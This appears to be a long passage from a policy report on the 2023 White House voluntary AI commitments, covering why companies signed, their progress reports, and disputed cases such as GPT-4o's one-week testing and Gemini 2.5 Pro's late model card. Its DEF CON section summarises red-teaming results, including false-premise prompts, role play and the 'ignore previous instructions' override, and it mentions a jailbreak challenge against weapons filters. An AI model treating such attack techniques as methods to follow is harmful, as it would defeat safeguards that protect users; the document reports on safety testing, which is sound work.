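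The federal government was the largest buyer. In its fact sheet for the September signing, the White House promised draft guidance on how agencies should develop, procure and use AI. Ordoñez (2023) also reported for NPR, in *These tech giants are at the White House today*, that purchasing policies were on the way. When Biden signed the executive order on AI, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote in *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that the government's "massive purchasing power" could set the standard for trustworthy AI.

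Cohere's submission of 22 October contains the clearest link between the pledge and government business. On the first page, Cohere claimed to be the only developer of large language models to have signed both the White House commitments and Canada's voluntary code, which it had joined on 27 September (Cohere, 2023). On the next page, it asked federal agencies to buy AI from newer companies instead of established ones. Cohere used its signature as a credential, but the submission doesn't show whether it had signed for that reason or found the signature useful six weeks later.

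Palantir depended heavily on government contracts, but Karp (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, pitched commercial AI to the government at length in December without mentioning the commitments. This makes it harder to argue that Palantir signed to reassure buyers, though that would seem an obvious motive. Karp wanted Congress to require the Defense Department to buy commercial AI software where it was available, and to raise AI's share of the department's $842 billion budget request from about 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent. He did discuss the formal security accreditations that suppliers need, which he considered slow and costly, but signing the commitments does not exempt a supplier from those.

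Bids and sales documents from late 2023 and 2024 would be the best test of this explanation. It would be much stronger if suppliers regularly cited the pledge and buyers gave them credit for it. No buyer is known to have made signing a condition of purchase.

### A place among the leading developers

The White House called the eight signatories "leading AI companies", as it had called OpenAI, Google and the others in July. That description was valuable to a smaller developer. Cohere competed for customers and investors with companies many times its size, and in its October submission it called itself a "frontier foundational model developer" and listed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as competitors. When Stability AI joined the British government's AI summit that autumn, it similarly called itself the UK's leading generative AI firm, and Mostaque said that AI should benefit everyone, "not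 just big tech".

Some of the larger companies also pointed to the other signatories. Jain said that Palantir had made the commitments "along with other leading AI companies". Dally told senators that many companies developing frontier models had endorsed them too. But Nvidia was already well known because it supplied chips to most of those developers, and IBM and Adobe were well known too. Prestige is a plausible motive for Cohere, Stability AI and perhaps Scale AI, but not a very convincing one for the rest.

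Salesforce later described all eight as "enterprise AI companies", which set them apart from the developers that signed in July. In September, Cohere's Gomez made a similar distinction between selling AI to businesses and offering it directly to the public, but Cohere's submission a month later stressed its place at the frontier. Cohere seems to have used whichever description suited the audience.

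It would help to know whether any of the eight had asked to join in July. A company that wanted recognition as a leading developer would have tried to join the first list, which was shorter and drew more attention. Recognition would be a less likely motive for a company that had shown no interest until the administration called.

### A promise that cost little

Signing added little work for a company that already did much of what the pledge required. Adobe was working on provenance, Scale AI sold red-teaming, and Nvidia had its guardrails software. None of the September statements includes a new budget, a new team or a date for a first external test. The pledge also had no penalty for failure. Gizmodo's *Palantir Among First Tech Firms to Promise White House They Won’t Use AI for Evil* called the agreements vague and "relatively shallow", and noted that they did not require companies to reveal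 their training data.

The revised wording further reduced the burden on some signatories because it let responsibilities vary with a company's role. For model makers behind the frontier, such as Cohere and Stability AI, the new scope clause could increase the burden, because it covered more of their models than the July clause did. Such a company would have preferred to sign the July text if it cared only about limiting its obligations.

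It is not known who asked for the changes, and the companies barely mentioned them. Nvidia's announcement, *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety* (Finkle), described the commitments as the same eight agreements that the administration had released in July. Cohere did acknowledge a revision by referring to "Updated Voluntary Commitments".

Dally's testimony suggests that Nvidia may have expected the most demanding commitments to require little work. He reserved "frontier" for future models that would vastly exceed anything then available, and thought developers and millions of users had already explored models such as ChatGPT exhaustively. On that view, the serious testing would come later. This is an inference from his choice of words, and the scope clause Nvidia signed did not depend on his definition of "frontier".

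The pledge would have been just as cheap for hundreds of other software companies that did not sign, so low cost can't explain why these eight did, though it can explain why a company did not refuse. From outside, a promise that a company never expected to cost much can look the same as a sincere promise by a company with few staff for the work or little to report. Telling them apart would require knowing what each company spent on testing, security and reporting before and after it signed. Drafts of the September text would also help if they showed which company had asked for which exemption.

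### A request from the White House

The simplest explanation is that the administration asked them to. Officials had said in July that they would welcome more companies, and on 12 September the White House said it had "secured" a second round. Eight companies in such different businesses are unlikely to have volunteered separately for the same revised text on the same day. The administration also seems to have chosen them for breadth, which the official who spoke to Saenz presented as the point of the new round.

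The companies' statements fit this account. Finkle wrote that Nvidia had announced support for commitments "that the Biden Administration developed". Scale AI commended the White House for bringing the companies together, and Rao told Axios he was excited to see the White House "step in". They all described the initiative as the administration's, though none said outright that an official had approached the company first.

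Some of the eight would have found a request hard to turn down. Palantir and IBM sold to federal agencies. Nvidia needed the goodwill of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on its chips, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was one of the hosts on 12 September. There is no evidence that anyone linked the pledge to contracts or export licences, but companies in that position could work out for themselves that refusing would be unwise.

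A request explains when the companies signed and why they signed together much better than it explains why they agreed. Each company still had to decide that agreeing was worthwhile, and their reasons probably differed. Customers are the best-supported motive for Cohere and a reasonable guess for Salesforce and IBM. Adobe said it wanted government backing for its work on provenance. Nvidia's testimony suggests that its main concern was regulation. For Palantir and Stability AI, the evidence is too thin to identify a motive. The light burden of the commitments made agreement easier for all of them, except perhaps the smaller model makers.

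A list of the invited companies would be the best evidence for testing this account, especially if it included companies that had declined. Such a list may be among the Biden administration's presidential records. These records generally open to public requests five years after a president leaves office, which for Biden is January 2030.

### Apple in July 2024

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of generative features for its phones and computers, in June 2024. It signed the commitments the next month and released the first features to the public that autumn. Apple is not known to have explained why it signed.

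Several of the motives suggested for the September group fit Apple poorly. Biden had signed the executive order nine months before Apple joined, so Apple could not have hoped to shape it, although legislation was still possible. Apple also relied much less on government buyers than Palantir or IBM did. Ordinary customers mattered a great deal to Apple, and a promise about safety and privacy suited the launch of Apple Intelligence, which was meant to work with their messages, photographs and calendars. Apple was also late to generative AI and may have welcomed being listed with OpenAI and Google.

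Timing may also help explain why Apple signed. Before June 2024, Apple had no major generative product to which most of the commitments could apply. Once it announced one, it became the most conspicuous company missing from the list, and both Apple and the White House stood to gain from its signing. The White House announced the signing alongside a report on nine months of progress under the executive order, which let the administration present the pledge as still attracting support. It is not publicly known which side approached the other first.

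### Developers that did not sign

Several notable developers never joined, including Musk's xAI, the image-generator company Midjourney, Mistral AI in Paris, and Databricks, a data company that had just bought the model maker MosaicML. None is known to have given a public reason. The White House did not publish the names of the companies it had approached, so it is unclear whether these developers declined or were never asked.

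xAI and Mistral AI may not have signed because neither had released a model by 12 September 2023. Both later signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul in May 2024, so they had no objection in principle to such promises. Being French was not in itself an obstacle for Mistral, since the signatories included Cohere, a Canadian company, and Stability AI, a British one. The absence of Midjourney and Databricks is harder to explain, because both had widely used models in September 2023.

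These absences count somewhat against the idea that companies signed mainly because the pledge required little of them. It would have required about as little of Midjourney as of Stability AI, and Midjourney had as much reason to seek respectability. Stability AI may have received an invitation that Midjourney did not, or the two companies may have differed on what the promise was worth.

### Research on why firms join voluntary programmes

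Other industries have made such promises for longer. The best-known study is about Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association set up in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow environmental and safety codes, but the association had no explicit sanctions for those that did not follow them.

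Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic release figures that American plants must report to the government, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies were more likely to belong to the programme if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than their peers. Members then reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that it is hard for an industry to sustain effective self-regulation without explicit sanctions.

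The finding about which companies joined Responsible Care applies only partly to the White House pledge. Palantir fits the pattern of a well-known company with a reputation to repair. When it signed, Gizmodo reviewed the criticism of Palantir's work for immigration authorities and the police, and got no answer to questions about the company's government contracts. Nvidia, IBM and Adobe were large and well known, but few people outside the industry had heard of Cohere or Scale AI in 2023. Responsible Care was also a condition of belonging to the trade association, so some chemical companies accepted it to keep the other benefits of membership. The White House pledge was not tied to other benefits in this way.

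The pollution comparison is even harder to apply to the White House commitments. King and Lenox had ten years of data on hundreds of companies and a common measure of harm. The commitments have only sixteen signatories, and no official register records the harm each company's models do. King and Lenox's finding does show that a company that joins a programme without sanctions is not necessarily more careful than its competitors, or soon to become so.

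Alberto Aragón-Correa, Alfred Marcus and David Vogel (2020) reviewed research on how mandatory and voluntary pressures affect companies' environmental strategies. They concluded that voluntary pressure alone does not usually bring substantial improvement, and saw more promise in combining it with binding rules. The review covers environmental policy, where regulators have had decades to learn what to measure, so it offers no estimate of what an AI pledge might achieve. But its conclusion does apply to the September 2023 commitments, because the companies could reasonably expect an executive order within weeks and perhaps a law after that. A company that expects binding rules can treat a voluntary pledge as practice for them, but it loses that reason to keep spending money on the pledge if it stops expecting the rules.

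## What the companies said they had done

Most of the evidence that companies kept the 2023 commitments comes from the companies themselves, in policy papers, blog posts, tracking pages and replies to reporters. These accounts can show that the pledge changed something only if they describe work a company was not already doing when it signed, so they have to be compared with what the industry did before July 2023.

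### Practice before the pledge

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, compared the commitments with existing practice in a column of 22 July 2023, which Voonze carried as *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* He wrote that all seven July signatories already tested their models for security flaws before release, so on one level the red-teaming commitment wasn't new. He also found it vague. The law firm WilmerHale also told its clients, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), that many AI companies already practised red-teaming and that the commitment didn't specify a common series of tests.

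White House officials acknowledged to Diamond that some companies had already enacted some of the commitments, but argued that the pledges as a whole would raise standards. On the day it signed, OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to pilot and refine concrete governance practices", which suggests that this work was already under way.

Outside testing was less common than internal testing, but some had taken place. Roose mentioned that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran "autonomous replication" tests on unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These tests cover much the same risk as the commitments' item on self-replication. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published three days before the White House announcement, described red-teaming by more than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors. Meta could therefore have claimed external red-teaming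 before it made the commitment, though it is debatable whether hired vendors count as independent.

Several companies also published information about their models in academic papers and blog posts, and a few, including OpenAI and Anthropic, issued system cards. But they withheld some details. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how much training data it had used, citing both competition and safety. Roose doubted that the White House wanted to force companies to disclose such figures, and suspected that it mainly wanted them to tell each other about the risks their models posed.

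The companies had done more on some of the remaining commitments than on others. OpenAI had opened a bug bounty in April 2023, but it paid for ordinary security flaws and excluded the content of a model's answers, such as dangerous advice from ChatGPT. The weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked online in March, about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Google had said in May that it was building watermarks into its models. The pledge therefore had the most room to change external testing at companies that did little of it, rewards for finding unsafe behaviour, and information sharing between competitors.

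### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they signed. Each had promised in the second commitment to establish or join such a forum, and no industry body devoted to frontier models existed at the time. The Forum is the clearest example of a new step that a company could report. The founders had presumably discussed it while they negotiated the pledge, so it may have resulted more from those talks than from the signing.

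The Forum restricted membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, which it defined as large models exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. This definition nearly matches the scope clause of the July text, and a data labeller or a vendor of design software was unlikely to qualify. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. None of the September signatories belonged to the Forum at the end of 2024, although they had all made the same promise to establish or join such a body. They could still keep that promise in other ways, such as by joining the consortium that the US AI Safety Institute set up in February 2024.

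In October 2023 the Forum appointed Chris Meserole, formerly of the Brookings Institution, as its executive director. Together with several philanthropic donors, it also announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent research on AI safety. The Forum has since published guidance on evaluating frontier models. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

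The companies founded their forum within a week, but took another twenty months to announce that agreement, which set formal terms for exchanging the kind of information the second commitment describes. They may have shared some of it informally before then. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to extend the exchange to a broader range of outside organisations. Membership is easy to verify, but its usefulness is harder to judge because neither the number of warnings members have exchanged nor what they did in response is public.

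### Progress reports from 2023 and 2024

Companies wrote their first detailed accounts for the British government. Before the AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, ministers there asked leading developers to publish their safety policies under nine headings, most of which matched White House commitments. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published papers in response. The papers show how the companies organised their safety work, but they appeared only three months after the July signing, and much of what they describe, such as the testing of GPT-4 and Llama 2, happened before it.

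OpenAI published another safety update in May 2024 for the summit in Seoul. It listed ten practices, beginning with testing before release, and reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the risks of its new model, GPT-4o. This figure is better evidence than a general statement that the company works with experts, because someone could in principle check it. But it does not show how long each expert had, which version of the model they tested, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

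Amazon's progress update followed in June 2024. The company counted more than 70 tools, services and internal mechanisms that supported responsible AI, and more than 500 papers, studies and blog posts that it had published or funded. These counts of activity might be relevant to the commitment on societal research, which sets no measurable target, but they don't show whether outsiders tested a particular Amazon model for biological risks. Google gave its own account a more confident title, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*.

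Salesforce, one of the September 2023 signatories, published *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* on 23 September 2024. It is unclear whether Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI or Stability AI ever published a comparable account organised around the pledge. Product documentation is a poor substitute because readers have to work out which of the eight commitments each document is supposed to satisfy.

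Neither text required a progress report. The sixth commitment covers reports on new models, but a company could publish one for every release without ever reporting on its bounties or its protection of weights. Outsiders who wanted a fuller account had to ask for it, and seventeen months after the signing there was still no regular date on which any company had to answer. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon's press office asking for a statement on its progress under the White House commitments and a separate accord on AI and elections. In correspondence released by the Brennan Center (2025), Heather Layman, a communications manager at Amazon, promised responses by the following Tuesday.

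### The first-anniversary survey

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven companies that had signed in July 2023 what they had done in the first year, and published the results in MIT Technology Review as *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Six companies answered, but Inflection, whose co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had by then left to lead Microsoft's AI work, declined to comment.

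All six said that internal and external testers had probed their models. OpenAI described a team that tested for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for a model's ability to persuade people to do harmful things. Google had tested its Gemini model on elections, societal risks and national security. Microsoft had worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to reduce the risk of abusive deepfakes from its image generator. Meta had evaluated Llama 3 for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation.

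Not all seven companies had committed to outside testing before July 2023, so six positive answers a year later look like progress. How much progress depends on what the companies meant by external testers. NewsGuard's expertise is in misinformation, and its work on an image generator reveals little about whether a language model could help someone make a pathogen. Meta's answer could also have applied to Llama 2, which predated the pledge.

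The companies reported progress on watermarks too. Google had introduced SynthID, which hides a signal in AI-generated content that software can detect. Amazon had begun adding an invisible mark to images from its Titan generator, and Meta had developed methods for marking images and speech. Anthropic had built no watermarking tool because its model, Claude, did not produce images. This was a legitimate reason, since the commitment covers only sound and images.

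Heikkilä asked outside researchers to review the replies. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products, but thought they were "nowhere near" what good governance or the protection of rights required. She objected that many companies still made unsubstantiated claims, such as that their products could surpass human intelligence. She also wanted independent researchers to have broader access to the models.

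Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University said it was not clear what the commitments had changed, or whether the companies would have taken the same measures anyway. He also wanted evidence that the measures worked. Amazon and Anthropic, for instance, had reported working with Thorn, a child-protection organisation, but a partnership alone does not show that a model has become less dangerous to children. He thought that sharing information through non-profits the companies funded might not be in the spirit of the pledge.

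In its summary, the magazine credited the commitments with better red-teaming and watermarks, but not with meaningful transparency or accountability. The evidence better supports Bommasani's caution about crediting the commitments. Google had announced its watermarking plans two months before it signed, and every company had commercial reasons to test products it was selling to millions of people. The survey is good evidence of what six companies were willing to claim in July 2024, with the advantage that all six answered the same questions.

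Four months later, Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, obtained similar answers for MLex, a regulatory news service. All the July signatories except Inflection gave details of their steps, and Inflection's chief executive said the company had continued red-teaming. Ben Buchanan, then a White House adviser on AI, said that companies had kept the promise to publish model cards. Buchanan had helped write the pledge, according to Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, so he was well placed to know what the promise meant but also had an interest in its success. Sanger also reported that he has consulted for Anthropic and other companies. Miller reported the companies' assurances alongside warnings that their own former employees and board members had given lawmakers.

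### Anthropic's record from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed continuing account, on a page that tracks all its voluntary commitments. At launch, the page listed 72 promises made over sixteen months, MLex reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. Anthropic archives older versions, so readers can compare the version headed November 2024 with the one from July 2026.

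| Subject in the 2023 text | Account headed November 2024 | Account of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external red-teaming | Reports both | Reports both |
| Outside evaluators | UK and US AI Safety Institutes, METR | The same three, two of them under new names |
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | A threshold for these and nuclear weapons that triggers stronger safeguards | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons; a separate framework also covers radiological and nuclear threats |
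| Cyber capabilities | Studied as a further risk | Covered by the separate framework |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Not listed as a risk area | Not listed as a risk area |
| Self-replication | Not named, but autonomous capabilities are | Not named, but autonomous capabilities and loss of control are |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Listed |
| Bounties | Two private programmes, one for safety problems in models | Several programmes, including one for flaws in the filters that block harmful content |
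| Reports on models | A card or addendum with each new model | A card or addendum with each new model family, plus risk reports every three to six months |

Both versions address most of the testing commitment. Anthropic named its external evaluators, which makes its claim of outside testing more credible than a bare reference to experts, because each organisation could contradict it. Its work with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) continued a relationship from before the pledge, since METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that had already tested Anthropic's models. Testing by the British and American institutes was new, because neither existed in July 2023. The pledge may not have caused that testing, though, since both governments had set up the institutes to do such work.

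The bounty for finding unsafe behaviour also went beyond what OpenAI had offered in April 2023. There is less evidence on the protection of weights. In the earlier version, Anthropic listed its security measures under a heading that mentioned insider threats, but none of them was a programme for detecting such threats, which the third commitment requires. By July 2026 the heading no longer mentioned insiders. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a company may have good reason to keep such a programme secret. Secrecy protects the weights, but it also means the public cannot tell whether the programme exists.

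Anthropic's wording is often cautious. In both versions, it says it "may employ" the listed tests, which does not commit it to using any of them on a particular model. Readers have to check a model's system card to learn what Anthropic did before releasing it. The change from a document for each new model to one for each new model family is small, but it could matter under the sixth commitment, which calls for a report on every significant new release in scope. How much it matters depends largely on how readily Anthropic issues an addendum when it adds a stronger model to an existing family.

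Anthropic also keeps editing the page. The version headed November 2024 includes the Anthropic Economic Index, a project on how people use AI at work, which Anthropic dates elsewhere to February 2025. Someone must have changed the text without changing the date, so the page is not reliable evidence of what Anthropic claimed at the end of 2024.

It is hard to connect any of this work specifically to the White House pledge. Anthropic labels most sections of the page with the commitments they relate to, such as the G7's code of conduct and the pledge companies made in Seoul. No section label in either version names the 2023 White House commitments, although they appear fourth in the list at the end of the earlier version. After Anthropic removed Biden-era commitments from its website in early 2025, it told TechCrunch that it remained committed to them, according to a copy of the report in All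 Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. By 2026 Anthropic also had a legal reason for some of the testing, because it used its newer risk framework to comply with a Californian law on frontier AI.

The same table would look very different for other signatories. Nearly every row applies to Anthropic because it trains the models it sells, but a missing model card is not necessarily a failure for Palantir or Scale AI.

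### What a company can establish about itself

A self-report is most useful when it contains details that others can confirm, such as the evaluator's name, the test dates and the model version. Its omissions can also count against the company. If a developer leaves self-replication out of an otherwise detailed list of risks, a reader can reasonably ask whether anyone tested for it. But a missing report does not prove that the work wasn't done, because a small company may not have the staff to write up all its testing.

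Even an accurate account of a test can leave the model's safety uncertain. In September 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluation was far from able to ensure that systems always behave as people intend (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations were becoming less accurate as they expanded from single models to whole systems and groups of AI agents. This is a particular problem for the promise to examine tool use and interactions between systems, where results can vary in the most ways.

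Roose pointed out in 2023 that companies funded and oversaw many of the safety tests on their own models, which created an obvious conflict of interest. Three years later, NPR found that outside evaluators still worked without uniform rules and had less power than the companies they assessed. A card that reports external red-teaming is therefore stronger evidence if it also states who paid the testers, what access they had and whether they could publish their findings without company approval.

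Companies can describe their work accurately and still claim credit for it under the wrong commitment. Meta counted its public model documentation as information sharing. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, treat information sharing and public reporting as separate commitments and judge each by its own set of yes-or-no questions. They assess information sharing by whether a company shares information with other companies and with governments, whether it belongs to a forum, and whether that forum shares information on risks.

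Meta's case for counting model cards as information sharing has some merit, since governments and competitors can read public documents and the British request of 2023 had put model reporting and information sharing under a single heading. But the second commitment covers dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and developers have good reason to keep some of that information private. If someone finds a reliable way to make a model give instructions for a weapon, publishing the method would help attackers, while a private warning would let other developers check their own models. Accepting model cards as information sharing would also let a company meet two commitments with one document. Meta had a stronger case for meeting the second commitment after it joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024.

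## What reported cases and actual tests show

Company reports depend on what companies chose to disclose. Outside tests and disputes over particular releases give better evidence of what companies did, but they mostly cover the best-known July signatories.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, three weeks after the first companies signed, visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas spent two and a half days trying to make eight language models fail. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, four of the eight September signatories, were thus involved a month before they signed.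 The release does not mention the other four, Adobe, IBM, Palantir and Salesforce, or Amazon and Inflection from the July group. Hugging Face never signed the commitments.

The exercise drew 2,244 people, including 220 community college students. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to do a sum wrong or to describe an invented city as real. They held 17,469 conversations and submitted 2,702 results for judging. *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, a Washington Post article that ITPro Today carried, gives the success rates from the organisers' report of April 2024:

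| What contestants tried to get from a chatbot | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number, or control of a fictitious company's network | More than half |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection, such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise the majority | 40% |
| A claim that some group of people is less valuable than another | 24% |
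| An excuse for a human rights violation, such as forced child labour | 20% |

These figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, because people made only about one submission for every six conversations and presumably submitted the attempts they thought had worked. The easiest way to mislead a chatbot was to build a false claim into the question. When one contestant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, the chatbot described the country's rich iron reserves. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. The Post reported that the chatbots mostly resisted familiar versions of role play, but the report's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play among the successful strategies.

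Readers can't use the results to compare companies such as Cohere and Nvidia, because the published conversations did not name the vendors and the systems were not equivalent. Some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra layers of protection. Cohere and Google employees co-wrote the report, which describes its analysis as independent.

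*Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, described the red-teaming event as in line with the commitments on external testing. The event was external testing, but the pledge did not cause it, because the administration had announced the event in May, before the companies made the pledge. The event also covered only part of what the companies promised to examine. The report grouped the challenges under factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity, which covered societal risks and some security problems, but it had no category for biological weapons or self-replication.

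The companies may also have had trouble using the findings they received. *Generative Red Team 3*, an announcement by AI Village, one of the organisers, acknowledged that the findings from this exercise and its 2024 successor came in formats that vendors found difficult to use at scale. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, praised the 2024 event for its attention to process and rigour, but still asked how companies were making sure that red-teaming would prevent harm.

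### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal carried, that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

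OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. She also said it had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the testing team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took one week. He thought that was enough time to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach.

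He also described preparations that make the week look less careless. The team had done practice runs and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had agreed with senior executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that had already been tested. But the advisory group had been warned that it would have little time to review the results.

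OpenAI did not break the text of the red-teaming commitment, which sets no minimum duration for testing. But people who heard that companies would test their models before release could reasonably assume that the results might delay the release, and OpenAI had arranged to launch on the same date whatever the results were.

OpenAI took much longer to report on GPT-4o than to test it, publishing the system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. The commitment on public reporting sets no deadline, so this delay did not violate it either.

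### Bug bounties and self-replication

In July 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers' safety work for the AI Lab Watch project, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. He said the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta also excluded important problems, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The article includes no reply from the companies on this point.

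The fourth commitment lets companies add their AI systems to an existing bug bounty. A company that pays for reports of security flaws in its chatbot's website can therefore claim to have kept the commitment, although such a bounty does little to find out whether the chatbot will help someone make a poison. Stein-Perlman himself thought that a bounty excluding many model problems "arguably complies with the commitment". Companies could also use contests or prizes to meet the commitment, so one that supplied a model at DEF CON might have cited that event.

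Some companies later paid for the kind of finding he had in mind. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a February 2025 challenge in which Anthropic invited outsiders to get past filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The aim was to find one technique that worked on all eight levels. Four people passed every level, one of them with such a technique. Later that year, OpenAI offered a bounty for jailbreaks of its biological safeguards. It also ran a public red-teaming challenge. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* objected that the company should say more about what it did with the findings, which the 2023 text does not require.

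Stein-Perlman also complained that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, although the red-teaming commitment names this risk. A Meta spokesperson said the company did not specifically test for self-replication but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyber operations autonomously, which could be considered a precursor.

Of the complaints about testing, the one about Meta and self-replication comes closest to describing a breach. Meta promised "significant attention" to self-replication but acknowledged that it ran no specific test for it. Its defence has some merit, because a model that can't break into or operate another computer would struggle to copy itself there. But a model might copy itself to a machine it already has permission to use, and a test of hacking ability could miss that.

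Whether Meta had to run such a test depends on the scope clause. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was in scope only if the threshold was fixed at GPT-4's level. If it was, Meta probably broke the commitment, unless autonomous cyber tests count as significant attention to self-replication. If the threshold moved with the frontier, Meta did not break it. The case against Microsoft is weaker because it rests only on the absence of published tests, and Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI's models for its most capable products.

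### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in Fortune that this broke Google's promise to the White House and its later pledges to the G7 governments and at the Seoul summit. Google had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the White House commitments would cover it even if their threshold rises as leading models improve.

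The company gave several answers over the following months:

- On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was on its way.
- On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental". Google had by then opened it to all its free users, as TIME later pointed out.
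- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short card. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate".
- On 28 April it published a 17-page version with details of specific evaluations. This version mentioned external testers but did not name them.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy organisation, called the first card "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. The first possibility would be much worse. Google's statement of 2 April contradicts it, but no outsider could check that statement at the time.

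In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of failing to honour its commitments. They relied on the Seoul pledge, which fits their complaint better than the White House text because it requires companies to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, argues in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google explicitly broke this promise when it would not answer reporters' questions. After the letter, Google told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, and that it had given the model to the British government's AI Security Institute only after release.

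The 2023 text does not say when a report is due, so Google did not break it by publishing late. But Google seems not to have given its safety evaluations and adversarial test results in any detail until 28 April, after the first card. On a strict reading, it had not met the commitment before then. A report that appears after millions of people have started using a model is also much less useful to them, and few people who heard the promise in July 2023 would have expected one so late.

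A case that attracted less attention is harder to judge under the same commitment. Google published late, but OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 at all because it was "not a frontier model", according to Kahn and Nolan. OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so that argument works if the July threshold moves with the frontier. If the threshold stayed at GPT-4, GPT-4.1 was almost certainly above it, and OpenAI broke the commitment by refusing to publish a report, unless the release was not "significant".

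### How far the cases can be generalised

All these disputes concern Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No comparable dispute over a September signatory is widely known, but this is weak evidence that those companies did better. The GPT-4o story depended on insiders willing to talk and a newspaper that thought readers would care, and both would be less likely if Cohere or IBM failed to publish a model card.

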